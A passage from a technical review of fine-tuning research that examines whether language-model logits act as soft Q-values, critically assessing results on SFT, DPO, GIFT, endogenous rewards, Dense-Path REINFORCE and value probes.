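The smaller learning rate barely changed the SFT models but clearly improved results after DPO, especially for Mistral. The paper describes its best result as a relative gain of up to 25 per cent and an absolute gain of up to 6 points, from 15.6 to 21.5. But the relative gain calculated from the table is 38 per cent for that pair and 12 per cent for Llama with DPO.

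They repeated the comparison with SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model. Llama's score rose from 23.5 to 28.5, a relative gain of 21 per cent. This was Llama's largest improvement, but SimPO's implicit reward is not the log-ratio that the unified derivation depends on.

A smaller learning rate helped DPO on all three benchmarks but had mixed effects on SimPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, Mistral's score rose from 11.7 to 21.6 with DPO but fell from 22.6 to 14.9 with SimPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, the SimPO models' scores fell slightly with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, from 7.0 to 6.6 for Llama and from 6.5 to 6.3 for Mistral.

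The size of the gains is uncertain for two reasons. First, the baselines in the first row are public checkpoints from SimPO's developers, while the other models were newly trained in a different setup, so the learning rate may not be the only difference. Second, the paper reports only one run for each setting. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 20 per cent has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, before counting variation between training runs. Mistral's gain of 5.9 points is well beyond that error, but the alternative losses improve on the smaller learning rate by only 0.2 to 2.1 points, which is not well beyond it.

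Without the length correction, squared Hellinger improved Mistral's win rate by 4.2 points, from 16.7 to 20.9. The correction halved this gain, so longer responses may explain part of it. Wang and colleagues also tried divergences whose conjugates contain logarithms and exponentials, such as KL and Jensen–Shannon. They clipped small numbers, but the losses still reached $6\times10^7$.

A lower learning rate keeps the model closer to the base model, but it also reduces overfitting. It may also leave the SFT model's distribution less sharply peaked, which would weaken the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland found in DPO. The results therefore don't show which of these changes caused the improvement. Running SFT at the usual learning rate with an explicit KL penalty would help separate the explanations. If the missing KL term is the cause, adding it back should give the same improvement.

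For both models, Pearson and squared Hellinger produced slightly weaker checkpoints than SFT at the first stage but slightly stronger ones after DPO. Whatever the reason, choosing an SFT checkpoint by its benchmark score could mean picking the wrong one for further training.

### Training on both losses together

Wang and colleagues tried training on SFT and DPO at the same time, which seems natural if both learn implicit rewards. They minimised the SFT loss plus $\lambda$ times the DPO loss on UltraFeedback, adjusting $\lambda$ according to how often the model ranked the preferred response above the rejected one. Every configuration did badly on the downstream benchmark.

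The rule for adjusting $\lambda$ may have partly caused the failure. As printed, it halves $\lambda$ when this accuracy is below the target (plus a small margin) and doubles it otherwise. Low accuracy therefore reduces the weight on the DPO loss, which lowers accuracy further, while high accuracy increases that weight. This drives $\lambda$ to an extreme instead of toward a balance. If the training code used the same rule, the failure is weak evidence about whether the two losses are compatible.

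A second experiment avoids this problem by splitting the data for each method into four parts and alternating between SFT and DPO. The table shows the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score after each stage.

| Round | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.86 | 8.11 |
| 2 | 4.63 | 11.94 |
| 3 | 4.83 | 13.30 |
| 4 | 5.13 | 5.02 |

Each return to SFT erased the visible gain from DPO and brought the score back to about 5. Some effect of the earlier rounds seems to have persisted, because the second and third DPO stages reached higher scores than the first. In the fourth round, DPO no longer helped. Even the best score, 13.30, is far below the score from a single SFT stage followed by a single DPO stage.

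Wang and colleagues conclude that the two objectives conflict in this setting. This is hard to reconcile with the view that both methods recover one underlying reward, but it is consistent with the weaker view that they only share a parametrisation. UltraChat's dialogues make one set of responses likely, UltraFeedback's judgements favor another, and the same logits can't fit both. Wang and colleagues suspect that joint training would do better on tasks where the demonstrations are close to optimal and the two rewards should therefore agree more.

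### Softer targets for SFT

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, make a similar complaint about SFT but change its target. SFT trains the model toward a distribution in which the demonstrated token has a probability of 1. GIFT, short for Gibbs Initialization with Finite Temperature, takes the base model's logits, adds a constant $k$ to the logit of the demonstrated token, and trains toward the resulting softmax. (The paper calls this constant $\beta$, but it corresponds to $1/\beta$ in the notation used here.) If the base model gives the demonstrated token a probability of $p$, the target is

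$$\frac{e^k p}{1+(e^k-1)p}.$$

The other tokens share the rest in the same proportions as in the base model. As $k$ grows, the target approaches that of SFT.

Zhao and colleagues derive this target from a reward of 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for every other, with a KL penalty toward the base model. Total variation, with its proper conjugate, leads to the same target at each token. For a single token with a single demonstration, the total variation between the model and the demonstration is 1 minus the probability of the demonstrated token. Minimising this plus $\beta$ times the KL penalty is the problem that GIFT solves, with $k=1/\beta$. This objective leads to SFT only in the limit of a vanishing penalty.

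Knowledge distillation gives another soft target, which mixes the demonstration with a small share $\alpha$ of the base model's distribution. The table shows how much probability each target gives to tokens other than the demonstrated one.

| Base probability of the demonstrated token | GIFT, k = 10 | GIFT, k = 20 | Distillation, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 | 0.005 |
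| 0.01 | 0.0045 | 0.0000002 | 0.0099 |
| 0.0001 | 0.31 | 0.00002 | 0.01 |

Distillation never leaves more than 1 per cent. With $k=10$, GIFT is almost identical to SFT on tokens to which the base model gave high probability, and much more lenient on tokens to which it gave low probability.

The first stage of the experiments used 10,000 mathematics problems with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the second stage used another 10,000 problems for reinforcement learning with GRPO. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics and coding benchmarks after both stages.

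| First stage | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.06 | 34.12 |
| Distillation, best α tested | 55.45 | 34.19 |
| GIFT | 59.55 | 39.07 |

As with the Pearson loss, the benefit appeared mainly after the second stage. Before reinforcement learning, GIFT was slightly less accurate than SFT when the model had one attempt at each mathematics problem. With eight attempts, Qwen solved 63.2 per cent after GIFT and 58.0 per cent after SFT, which suggests that GIFT had preserved more alternatives to explore. For Llama, the difference with eight attempts was less than 1 percentage point.

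The result for Llama, with $k=10$, is easier to explain because the targets for surprising tokens differ from SFT's. It includes a rise from 73.4 to 81.3 on GSM8K. For Qwen, Zhao and colleagues set $k=20$, where the target differs from SFT's by more than 1 percentage point only if the base model gave the demonstrated token a probability below about 0.0000002. It is unclear how such a small change could produce a gain of 4.5 points. Some of the gain may be variation between training runs, since the largest contribution, a rise from 13.3 to 23.3 on the AIME 2024 competition, is a difference of three problems out of 30.

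GIFT also didn't keep the models much closer to their bases, at least as measured by KL divergence. After the first stage, Llama's divergence from its base was 0.591 with GIFT and 0.589 with SFT, and Qwen's was 0.391 with GIFT and 0.400 with SFT. If SFT's missing KL term were harmful because it lets the model drift, a method that fixes the harm should reduce the drift. GIFT improved final accuracy with almost no change in drift, which suggests that the explanation is where the remaining probability goes, rather than the total distance from the base.

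Testing the learning-rate advice requires a different experiment. Zhao and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ for the first stage, half the usual rate in the instruction-following experiments, and didn't vary it, so we can't tell from their comparison whether plain SFT at a lower rate would have matched GIFT.

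## Rewards and values read from a trained model's logits

After SFT or DPO, we can use the correspondence to convert the model's logits into rewards for ranking complete responses, or into values for judging unfinished ones. We can compute these numbers for any model, even a bad one, so we need an independent measure of quality to tell whether they are useful.

### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that next-token prediction alone gives a language model a general-purpose reward model. They treat the logits $z$ as soft Q-values and solve the soft Bellman equation for the reward. At $\beta=\tau=1$ this gives

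$$\hat r(s,a) = z(s,a) - V(s') = \log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - V(s'),$$

where $V$ is again the log-sum-exp of the logits. They call $\hat r$ the endogenous reward. The claim that it measures quality rests on the training data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists the assumptions as near-optimal demonstrations and deterministic transitions.

Those assumptions still do not determine the state-dependent offsets. *LC-ERD* (2026) recovers rewards with the same formula, and an appendix tries to prove that logits and soft Q-values are identical by arguing that next-token prediction and inverse reinforcement learning have the same set of solutions. But shifting the offsets turns one solution into another, so the argument shows only that the logits are one possible Q-function.

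When the rewards are summed over a complete response, the intermediate offsets cancel, and the total is $\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(x)$. Two responses to the same prompt share $V(x)$, so the endogenous reward ranks them by log-probability. Li, Xu and colleagues note this and add that a response gets a high reward if it is frequent in the training data.

The paper's theorems describe an unweighted total of the token rewards, but its experiments multiply the reward of the $h$-th token by $\gamma^{h-1}$, on the grounds that early tokens influence later ones. One preference benchmark and the reinforcement learning experiments use $\gamma=0.95$, which puts just over half of the weight on the first 14 tokens of a long response. The main benchmark uses $\gamma=0.93$ with a minimum weight of 0.03. The paper gives no results for the unweighted total.

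Discounting also makes the ranking depend on the offsets. For a response of $H$ tokens that starts in state $s_1$,

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\gamma^{h-1}\hat r(s_h,a_h) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\gamma^{h-1}\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h) + V(s_1) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{h=2}^{H}\gamma^{h-2}V(s_h).$$

The last term is roughly an average of the log-sum-exp over the early part of the response. In the tree with four responses, at $\gamma=0.95$, the original logits give AA a discounted total of 1.9 and BA a total of 0.95. Adding 20 to both logits after A changes no probability, but it lowers AA's total to 0.9, below BA's.

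The offsets cause a similar problem for a claim about generative verifiers. These verifiers show a model a question and an answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Li, Xu and colleagues present them as a special case of their formula, but the formula gives the raw logit of "Yes", not its probability. Because the prompt now contains the answer, $V(x)$ differs between two answers and no longer cancels. If the logits of "Yes" and "No" are 5 and 6 for one answer and 3 and 1 for another, the raw logit favours the first answer, though the probability of "Yes" is 0.27 for the first and 0.88 for the second.

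### Accuracy on preference benchmarks

The main test is RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two responses and guessing is right 50 per cent of the time. Li, Xu and colleagues compared the endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a generative verifier built on the same model and with reward models that other groups trained. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
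|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Generative verifier | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| tulu-2-dpo-13b | 66.4 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 85.4 | 37.7 | 63.8 |

The endogenous reward is close to a log-probability, so it is surprising that it does this well without further training, but its lead of 0.1 points over the best trained model means little. For the trained models, the average over the four subject areas and the average over the three difficulty levels agree to within about 0.1. For the endogenous reward, these averages are 71.5 and 70.2, so its row may use a different calculation.

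The endogenous reward does well on chat and safety, but its accuracy on code and hard pairs is close to guessing. Asking the model for a verdict worked better on mathematics and hard pairs. This would make sense if log-probability mainly separates typical replies from odd ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had also been through its developers' preference training, which makes preferred kinds of reply more probable. The theory requires the signal to come from next-token prediction, and repeating the test on the base version would show how much of it does.

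On a second benchmark, which covers many individual preferences, the endogenous reward averaged 59.3 per cent. A verifier that compares the two responses directly averaged 56.9 per cent, and one that scores each response separately averaged 34.4 per cent. The last figure is well below chance, so at least one baseline was weak.

Li, Xu and colleagues also tested whether a prompt can change which responses get a higher reward. They used preference data from four fields and gave the model a system prompt for each. Every prompt did best on its own field's data. On academic pairs, for example, the academic prompt reached 76.9 per cent and the entertainment prompt 30.4. A trained reward model with fixed preferences can't easily do this. But any good language model gives academic prose more probability when asked for it, so the result shows that the model follows instructions, which it could do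 even if its logits weren't soft Q-values.

### What the guarantees cover

Two theorems about the method assume that the demonstrators are soft-optimal for some true reward, and use $\varepsilon$ for the largest error in any token's log-probability in any state. The first theorem shows that the probability of preferring one response to another, computed from the endogenous reward, is within $\beta H\varepsilon/2$ of the true probability. For $H=300$ tokens and $\beta=1$, this bound is below 1 only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0067, which means the model must get the probability of every token, including very rare ones, right to within about 0.7 per cent.

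In their second theorem, Li, Xu and colleagues bound how far a policy's return falls short of the demonstrators'. The bound grows with $H^2\varepsilon$ for the original model and with $H\varepsilon$ for the policy trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the endogenous reward. They conclude that reinforcement learning corrects the errors that accumulate when a model imitates token by token, and describe the result as the first theoretical proof that reinforcement learning works for language models.

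A smaller upper bound doesn't show that the policy is better, since the actual shortfall could be anywhere below it. The tree also suggests that the policy can improve on the demonstrators by no longer choosing at random, rather than by correcting errors. Suppose the model copies soft-optimal demonstrators perfectly, so that $\varepsilon=0$ and there are no errors to correct. Its average reward is 1.462. The policy in the theorem maximises reward without an entropy bonus, so it always answers AA and gets a reward of 2.

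### Sharpening

With an entropy bonus of weight $\beta$, the best policy for the reward $\log\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$, training leaves the model unchanged. At $\beta=0.5$, it squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If a model gives AA, AB, BA and BB probabilities of 60, 10, 20 and 10 per cent, the result is about 86, 2, 10 and 2 per cent. This makes the most common responses more common without giving the model any new information about which responses are good.

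Li, Xu and colleagues argue that a second round of their method can't help, because the trained policy is already optimal for the reward extracted from it. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the same reasoning implies that the first round can't help either. Any gain has to come from a smaller weight, discounting, or the point at which training stops.

Sharpening can still be useful. If a model gets a problem right 60 per cent of the time and its mistakes are spread over many different answers, concentrating on the most probable answer raises its accuracy. But methods that need less computation do something similar. Sampling each token of the tree at temperature 0.5, with no training, gives 82, 2, 12 and 3 per cent. A fair test of the endogenous reward would therefore compare it with low-temperature sampling or a search for probable responses.

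The reported experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems, with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. If the reward were the undiscounted log-probability and training reached its optimum, each response's probability would be proportional to the 101st power of its original probability, so the model would almost always give the response that was originally most probable. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8 per cent. The largest gain was on Minerva, from 12.1 to 22.8, and the smallest was on AIME 2024, from 19.0 to 20.4.

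Sharpening removes low-probability detours, and the paper's example of an improved answer suggests this may be one cause of the improvement. The original model started well, then drifted into writing Python code and inventing the code's output until it ran out of function calls. After training, it gave a short and correct solution.

The baseline also depends on the evaluation set-up. Li, Xu and colleagues measured 63.0 per cent on MATH-500 for the original model and 67.4 after training. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, measured 46.0 for what appears to be the same original model. The two baselines differ by 17 points, about four times the gain that Li, Xu and colleagues measured from training.

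### Dense-Path REINFORCE

Li, Vu and colleagues, whose *Beyond Imitation* treats SFT as inverse soft Q-learning, use a different reward:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a\mid s) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{half}}(a\mid s).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{half}}$ is a checkpoint saved halfway through the same SFT run. They subtract its log-probability because log-probabilities are never positive, so a plain sum favours short responses. At an average of −0.5 per token, a 20-token answer scores −10 and a 200-token answer scores −100. Their algorithm, Dense-Path REINFORCE, starts from the SFT model and adjusts each token's probability according to the sum of the rewards from that token onwards.

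They trained four base models on 100,000 demonstrations from the Open-Orca dataset and used the same prompts for reinforcement learning. For the first three benchmarks in the table, GPT-4o compared each response with the SFT model's, so a score of 50 per cent means no improvement. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10.

| Base model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA | MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
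| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 5.74, 6.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3 | 55.2 | 59.8 | 6.83, 7.29 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 61.0 | 60.7 | 59.3 | 5.23, 5.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 | 58.9 | 66.8 | 5.32, 5.54 |

Every model improved on every benchmark with the same settings, and the method beat SPIN in every comparison. These results are better than one might expect from a reward that is a rearrangement of the model's own probabilities, so the next question is what that reward encourages.

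Maximising the log-ratio with a KL penalty of weight 1 toward the SFT model gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}^2/\pi_{\mathrm{half}}$. This policy applies the change from the second half of SFT once more. The table compares it with sharpening, which the same penalty produces when the reward is $\log\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ alone. The numbers are percentages for the tree, and the halfway checkpoint is invented.

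| Response | Halfway | SFT model | After sharpening | After extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 40 | 60 | 85.7 | 76.1 |
| AB | 20 | 10 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| BA | 30 | 20 | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| BB | 10 | 10 | 2.4 | 8.5 |

Sharpening lowers BB's probability because BB is rare. Extrapolation changes it little, because it didn't change in the second half of training. If the SFT model already matches the demonstrators, both methods move it away from them. Both raise the average reward under the tree's grader, who likes AA best, but would lower it under a grader who liked only BB.

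One experiment suggests that the gains come from more than sharpening. Li, Vu and colleagues sampled from the SFT model and the new model at several temperatures, using the LIMA prompts. A method that only reduced randomness should help most at temperature 1, where the SFT model is most random, but the new model's lead was slightly smaller there than at lower temperatures.

Response length is another possible explanation. Averaged over tokens drawn from the SFT model, the log-ratio equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{half}})$, which is never negative. At the start of reinforcement learning, each additional token therefore adds a positive reward on average. Subtracting the checkpoint may replace the preference for short responses with a preference for long ones, rather than simply cancel it as the paper argues. The win rates aren't corrected for length, and GPT-4 judges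 tend to prefer longer answers.

### Where the ablations conflict with the theory

Li, Vu and colleagues also removed parts of the method. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates against the SFT model.

| Base model | Full method | Value terms put back | Whole reward at the end | No checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 58.8 | 57.9 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3 | 55.0 | 55.9 | 46.6 |
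| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 61.0 | 53.9 | 46.6 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 | 63.5 | 65.6 | 50.6 |

Without the checkpoint, the reward is the plain log-probability. The model trained with this reward lost to the SFT model in 11 of the 12 comparisons across the three win-rate benchmarks, which is direct evidence against using total log-probability as a measure of quality.

The paper attributes the advantage of token rewards over a single reward at the end to better credit assignment. But in this kind of algorithm, subtracting a quantity that depends only on the preceding text leaves the average gradient unchanged, and the rewards of earlier tokens are such a quantity. Rewarding each token and giving the whole sum at the end therefore change the model in the same direction on average, and differ only in how noisy each update is. Less noise can matter a great deal, as it may have for Mistral, but it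 doesn't mean that the token rewards contain extra information about quality.

The second column raises a similar question. The paper defines this version as using the full reward $\log\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s')$ without a checkpoint. The paper's appendix proves that this reward and the plain log-probability have the same average gradient when finished responses have value zero. Yet this version did 8 to 13 points better than the one using the plain log-probability without a checkpoint. If it did subtract the checkpoint, it should match the full method on average. Either way, noise or details of the training code such as clipping must account for a large gap.

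The two papers also differ on discounting. Li, Vu and colleagues tried discount factors from 0.93 to 1 and got the best results at 1 on all four models, while Li, Xu and colleagues used 0.93 and 0.95. Li, Xu and colleagues were working partly with plain log-probabilities, where discounting also limits how much a long response can lose.

Nor does the theory guarantee the improvement. The bound on reward error in *Beyond Imitation* doesn't cover SFT, because it requires a curved penalty on rewards. A separate result says that if training raises the proxy return by $m$, the true return changes by at least

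$$m - 2H\,\|r-\hat r\|_\infty,$$

where the last factor is the largest error in any token's reward. But $\hat r$ is at best a shaped version of $r$, so this error can be large even when both rewards have the same optimal policy. In the tree, with a perfectly soft-optimal model and a uniform model in place of the checkpoint, the largest difference is 1.434. The bound then subtracts 5.7 from a proxy gain that can't exceed 2.

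Li, Vu and colleagues give only one example of credit assignment, though it is encouraging. They changed a multiplier in an overtime pay calculation from 1.2 to 2.2. The wrong digit received a low reward and most other tokens kept theirs, much as in the edited summaries that Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO.

### When the probable sentence is the dull one

Log-probability is well suited to mathematics as a reward, because correct solutions often agree and there are many ways to be wrong. Wang, Hou and colleagues tried it as a reward for writing, where the most expected sentence may be a cliché. They point out that the average of a fixed score is linear in the policy's probabilities, so without an entropy bonus the best policy always picks the highest-scoring option. They call the resulting shift toward predictable text "triviality bias".

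They looked for the problem in 10,000 texts, using three language models to mark exceptionally good sentences. With plain log-probability as the reward, the marked sentences averaged −1.11 per token and ordinary ones −1.08, so the ordinary sentences scored slightly higher. The highest-scoring sentences in each text included only 20.7 per cent of the marked ones.

Their correction adds a weighted log-ratio between the fine-tuned model $\pi_s$ and the model before fine-tuning $\pi_b$:

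$$r = \log\pi_s + k\,(1-\pi_s)^{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_s}{\pi_b}.$$

The factor $(1-\pi_s)^\lambda$ removes the bonus for tokens to which the fine-tuned model already assigns high probability. With this reward, marked sentences averaged −0.80 against −0.93 for the rest, and the share recovered rose to 35.8 per cent. On LongBench-Write, a test of long-form writing, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 83.1 after SFT, 84.5 after training on log-probability and 86.3 with the correction. Language models also judged the benchmarks, so their preferences may affect both results.

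The ablation seems to contradict the one for Dense-Path REINFORCE. The weighted log-ratio alone scored 76.2 and did worse than SFT on all nine benchmark measures, while log-probability alone did better than SFT on eight. Two differences could explain this. Wang, Hou and colleagues average the reward over tokens, which removes the pressure toward short responses that hurt plain log-probability in the earlier ablation. Their weighting of the log-ratio also favours rare tokens. At $\lambda=1$, a token whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.9 gets a reward of 0.11, while one that rises from 0.002 to 0.02 gets 2.26. Without the log-probability term, the reward would push the model toward such rare tokens.

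These rewards therefore depend heavily on how one handles length, rare tokens and the comparison model. The correspondence gives the reward as a log-probability, up to a shaping term, but doesn't determine these choices. The modifications that made the reward useful came from experiment.

### Implicit rewards on new wording

A reward model has to judge responses that differ from its training examples. In the RM-Bench comparison, the only DPO model, tulu-2-dpo-13b, scored 63.8, while the other three trained reward models scored 67.4 to 70.1. The models differ in size, age and training data, so this result alone is weak evidence against implicit rewards.

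*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how a training step on one response changes the score of another. The calculation is simplest if training adjusts only the output matrix, which turns hidden vectors into logits. Raising the log-probability of a token $v$ in one context then changes the log-probability of a token $y$ in another in proportion to

$$\langle e_y - \pi(\cdot\mid s_y),\; e_v - \pi(\cdot\mid s_v)\rangle\,\langle h_y, h_v\rangle,$$

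where $e_y$ is a vector with a 1 for token $y$ and zeros elsewhere, and $h_y$ and $h_v$ are the hidden vectors for the two contexts. The first factor always lies between −2 and 2, and it depends on whether the tokens are the same.

Suppose both contexts are "The color of the sky is", and the model gives "blue", "azure" and "green" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training on "blue" gives a first factor of 0.38 for "blue" and −0.42 for "azure", so the reward for "azure" falls even though it means nearly the same thing as "blue". An explicit reward model instead computes its score from a hidden vector for the whole response. If the vectors for the two sentences are similar, raising one sentence's score also raises the other's.

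This calculation holds the hidden vectors fixed, but real fine-tuning changes them too. Those changes can raise similar tokens together. When Razin and colleagues trained a model to prefer "Yes", for example, "yes" rose as well. A trained implicit reward may therefore generalise better than the calculation suggests, but it still depends on the probabilities of exact tokens.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues report some evidence for implicit rewards. During SFT, they measured the DPO loss on judged pairs of responses to AlpacaEval 2 prompts, and checkpoints with a lower loss tended to perform better on the benchmark. This rightly tests the reward against outside judgements. But the loss and the benchmark score may both simply improve as training proceeds, so the correlation doesn't show that a better implicit reward causes better responses.

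### Log-sum-exp as a state value

If the log-sum-exp of the logits worked as a value function, it would be convenient because computing it takes only one pass through the model. The usual alternative is to generate many continuations and count how often they succeed. Wang, Cheng and colleagues assumed that offsets vary less than values, and tested the log-sum-exp as a value function on solutions to MATH-500 problems.

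They split UltraChat into four parts and fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3 on each. They also used Llama-3-Instruct and Zephyr, which has a different base model. For each problem, they took one sampled solution, divided it into steps, and recorded every model's log-sum-exp at the end of each step. They then ranked the steps within each model and compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if two models agree on the order of every pair of steps, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they agree on none.

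All the coefficients were positive, and those among the four Llama copies were close to 1. Wang, Cheng and colleagues take this as indirect confirmation that the logits act as a value function.

But agreement between models doesn't show that their rankings are right. The four copies began with the same weights, and nothing in the SFT loss rewards changing the offsets, so we would expect their rankings to agree even if the log-sum-exp had nothing to do with value. Zephyr's agreement with the Llama models is more interesting because it can't come from a shared starting point, but it could still come from the text. Steps differ in length, punctuation and how predictable the next token is, and any of these might affect the size of the logits similarly across models.

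A direct test would be to generate many continuations of each partial solution and check whether a higher log-sum-exp goes with a higher rate of correct answers. The test should compare partial solutions to the same problem, because otherwise the two could be correlated just because the log-sum-exp is higher on easier problems. Even then, a soft value includes future entropy, so a step that leaves many ways to continue can have a high value without being more likely to lead to the right answer.

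The same paper tracks the log-sum-exp of the logits at the end of the prompt during SFT. It rose quickly and levelled off after about 150 steps, as did the benchmark scores of models trained with DPO from those checkpoints. The paper interprets this as SFT bringing the implicit reward into a reasonable range. But this log-sum-exp cancels when DPO compares two responses, so it can't affect the DPO loss directly. The two curves could also level off together without being linked, since many quantities, including the SFT loss, change quickly early in training and then level off.

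A further reason for doubt is that some pre-training recipes add a penalty on $(\log Z)^2$, called a z-loss, to keep the logits from drifting to extreme sizes. Here $\log Z$ is the log-sum-exp of the logits in a state at temperature 1. The next-token loss doesn't depend on the offset, so changing the offset to reduce the penalty doesn't increase that loss. If the logits are unrestricted, the combined loss is therefore lowest when $\log Z$ is exactly zero in every state, however small the penalty's weight.

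A model at that minimum would assign the same value to a promising solution and a hopeless one, though its probabilities could be identical to those of a model trained without the penalty. Its endogenous reward for each token would be just the log-probability. Real networks share parameters between states and may not reach the minimum, so some variation in value could remain. Measuring the spread of $\log Z$ over a set of texts would show how much. Kendall's coefficient wouldn't, because it uses only the order of the values and could be high even if they differed by only a thousandth.

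### Values in the hidden states

A model could also represent how well a solution is going without expressing it in the log-sum-exp. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for this information in the hidden states in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They cite the soft-optimal relation between policy and value as motivation and say that it isn't a proof. They study the current model's ordinary value, which is the probability that it will reach a correct answer.

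They trained a small network, or probe, to predict this value from the hidden state at one layer, using the correctness of the model's answers as the reward. Then they removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The probe predicted success about as well from the remaining coordinates, which they call value neurons, even when these were fewer than 1 per cent of the total. Its predictions were only moderately accurate before the model had written anything. At the end of the response, the area under the ROC curve was mostly above 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

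To test whether the model uses these coordinates, researchers set the top 1 per cent of them to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 75.2 per cent before this change.

| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 |

Removing the value neurons in layer 2 also lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent, but had little effect on two tests of factual recall. The drop shows that these neurons matter for reasoning, though not necessarily because they represent value. Xu and colleagues warn that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and removing those could disrupt a long calculation for reasons unrelated to value.

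The important difference for the correspondence is that they had to train a probe on correct and incorrect answers to obtain the value, and the information was in early layers, well before the output logits. They also trained a probe for next-token prediction, and its top neurons overlapped with the value neurons by only 0.7 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent expected by chance. A model can therefore contain useful value information even if the log-sum-exp of its logits is a poor measure of it.

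### Scoring unfinished responses

Value estimates are particularly useful during generation, when they let a system drop weak continuations early and save computation. In theory, a DPO model's log-ratios provide such estimates. If the model is optimal under the KL penalty, the log-ratios of an unfinished response add up to the reward so far plus the value of what can follow, minus a constant for the prompt. Unlike the log-sum-exp, this sum doesn't depend on the logit offsets. In the tree with a uniform reference model, the beginning A scores 0.194 and B scores −0.240, so a search would keep A over B before generating either ending.

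However, DPO may fit its comparisons without learning these scores. Two models fitted the comparison of AA with BA equally well. The one that credits the first token scores the beginning A at 0.380 and the beginning B at −0.620. The one that credits the second token scores both at zero, so its scores cannot guide a search.

Xu and colleagues train on unfinished responses directly. They generate several continuations from the end of each paragraph to estimate the chance of success at that point, then train a second probe to predict how much each paragraph changed that chance. They call the probe's most important inputs dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal errors in predicted reward, and use its predictions to guide a search. This requires many extra samples during training, but the probe learns which beginnings lead to correct answers, information that comparisons between finished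 responses may not provide.

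## Fine-tuning methods that train logits as Q-values

The probes in the last section could predict success because they were trained on outcomes. SFT and DPO don't train the log-sum-exp of the logits this way. Other methods train the logits directly on outcomes, adjusting the model to satisfy the soft Bellman equation for a chosen reward, such as 1 for a correct answer. If the training succeeds completely, the logits are soft Q-values for that reward.

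### The path-consistency loss

As in the token-level derivation of DPO, the total reward of a complete response equals $V(s_0)$ plus $\beta$ times the sum of the optimal policy's token log-ratios. Nachum and colleagues turned the entropy version of this identity into a loss in 2017. For a language model with a KL penalty, the loss is the squared gap between the two sides:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - V(s_0) - \beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)^2\right].$$

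The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ can contain responses from any source.

This example uses the response AA from the tree with four responses, with $\beta=1$ and a reference model that picks tokens at random. Before training, the log-ratio is zero. If the estimate of $V(s_0)$ also starts at zero, the gap is 2 and the loss is 4. At the optimum, $V(s_0)$ is 1.240 and the log-ratio of AA is 0.760, so the loss is zero. The table shows the loss for the half-trained model from earlier, calculated with the correct $V(s_0)$. That model starts with A 55 per cent of the time and follows it with another A 70 per cent of the time.

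| Response | Reward | Log-ratio | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 0.432 | 0.328 | 0.108 |
| AB | 0 | −0.416 | −0.825 | 0.680 |
| BA or BB | 1 | −0.105 | −0.135 | 0.018 |

This model's error on AB barely affected its sum of reward and entropy, but the error shows up clearly in the squared gap, as long as AB appears in the data.

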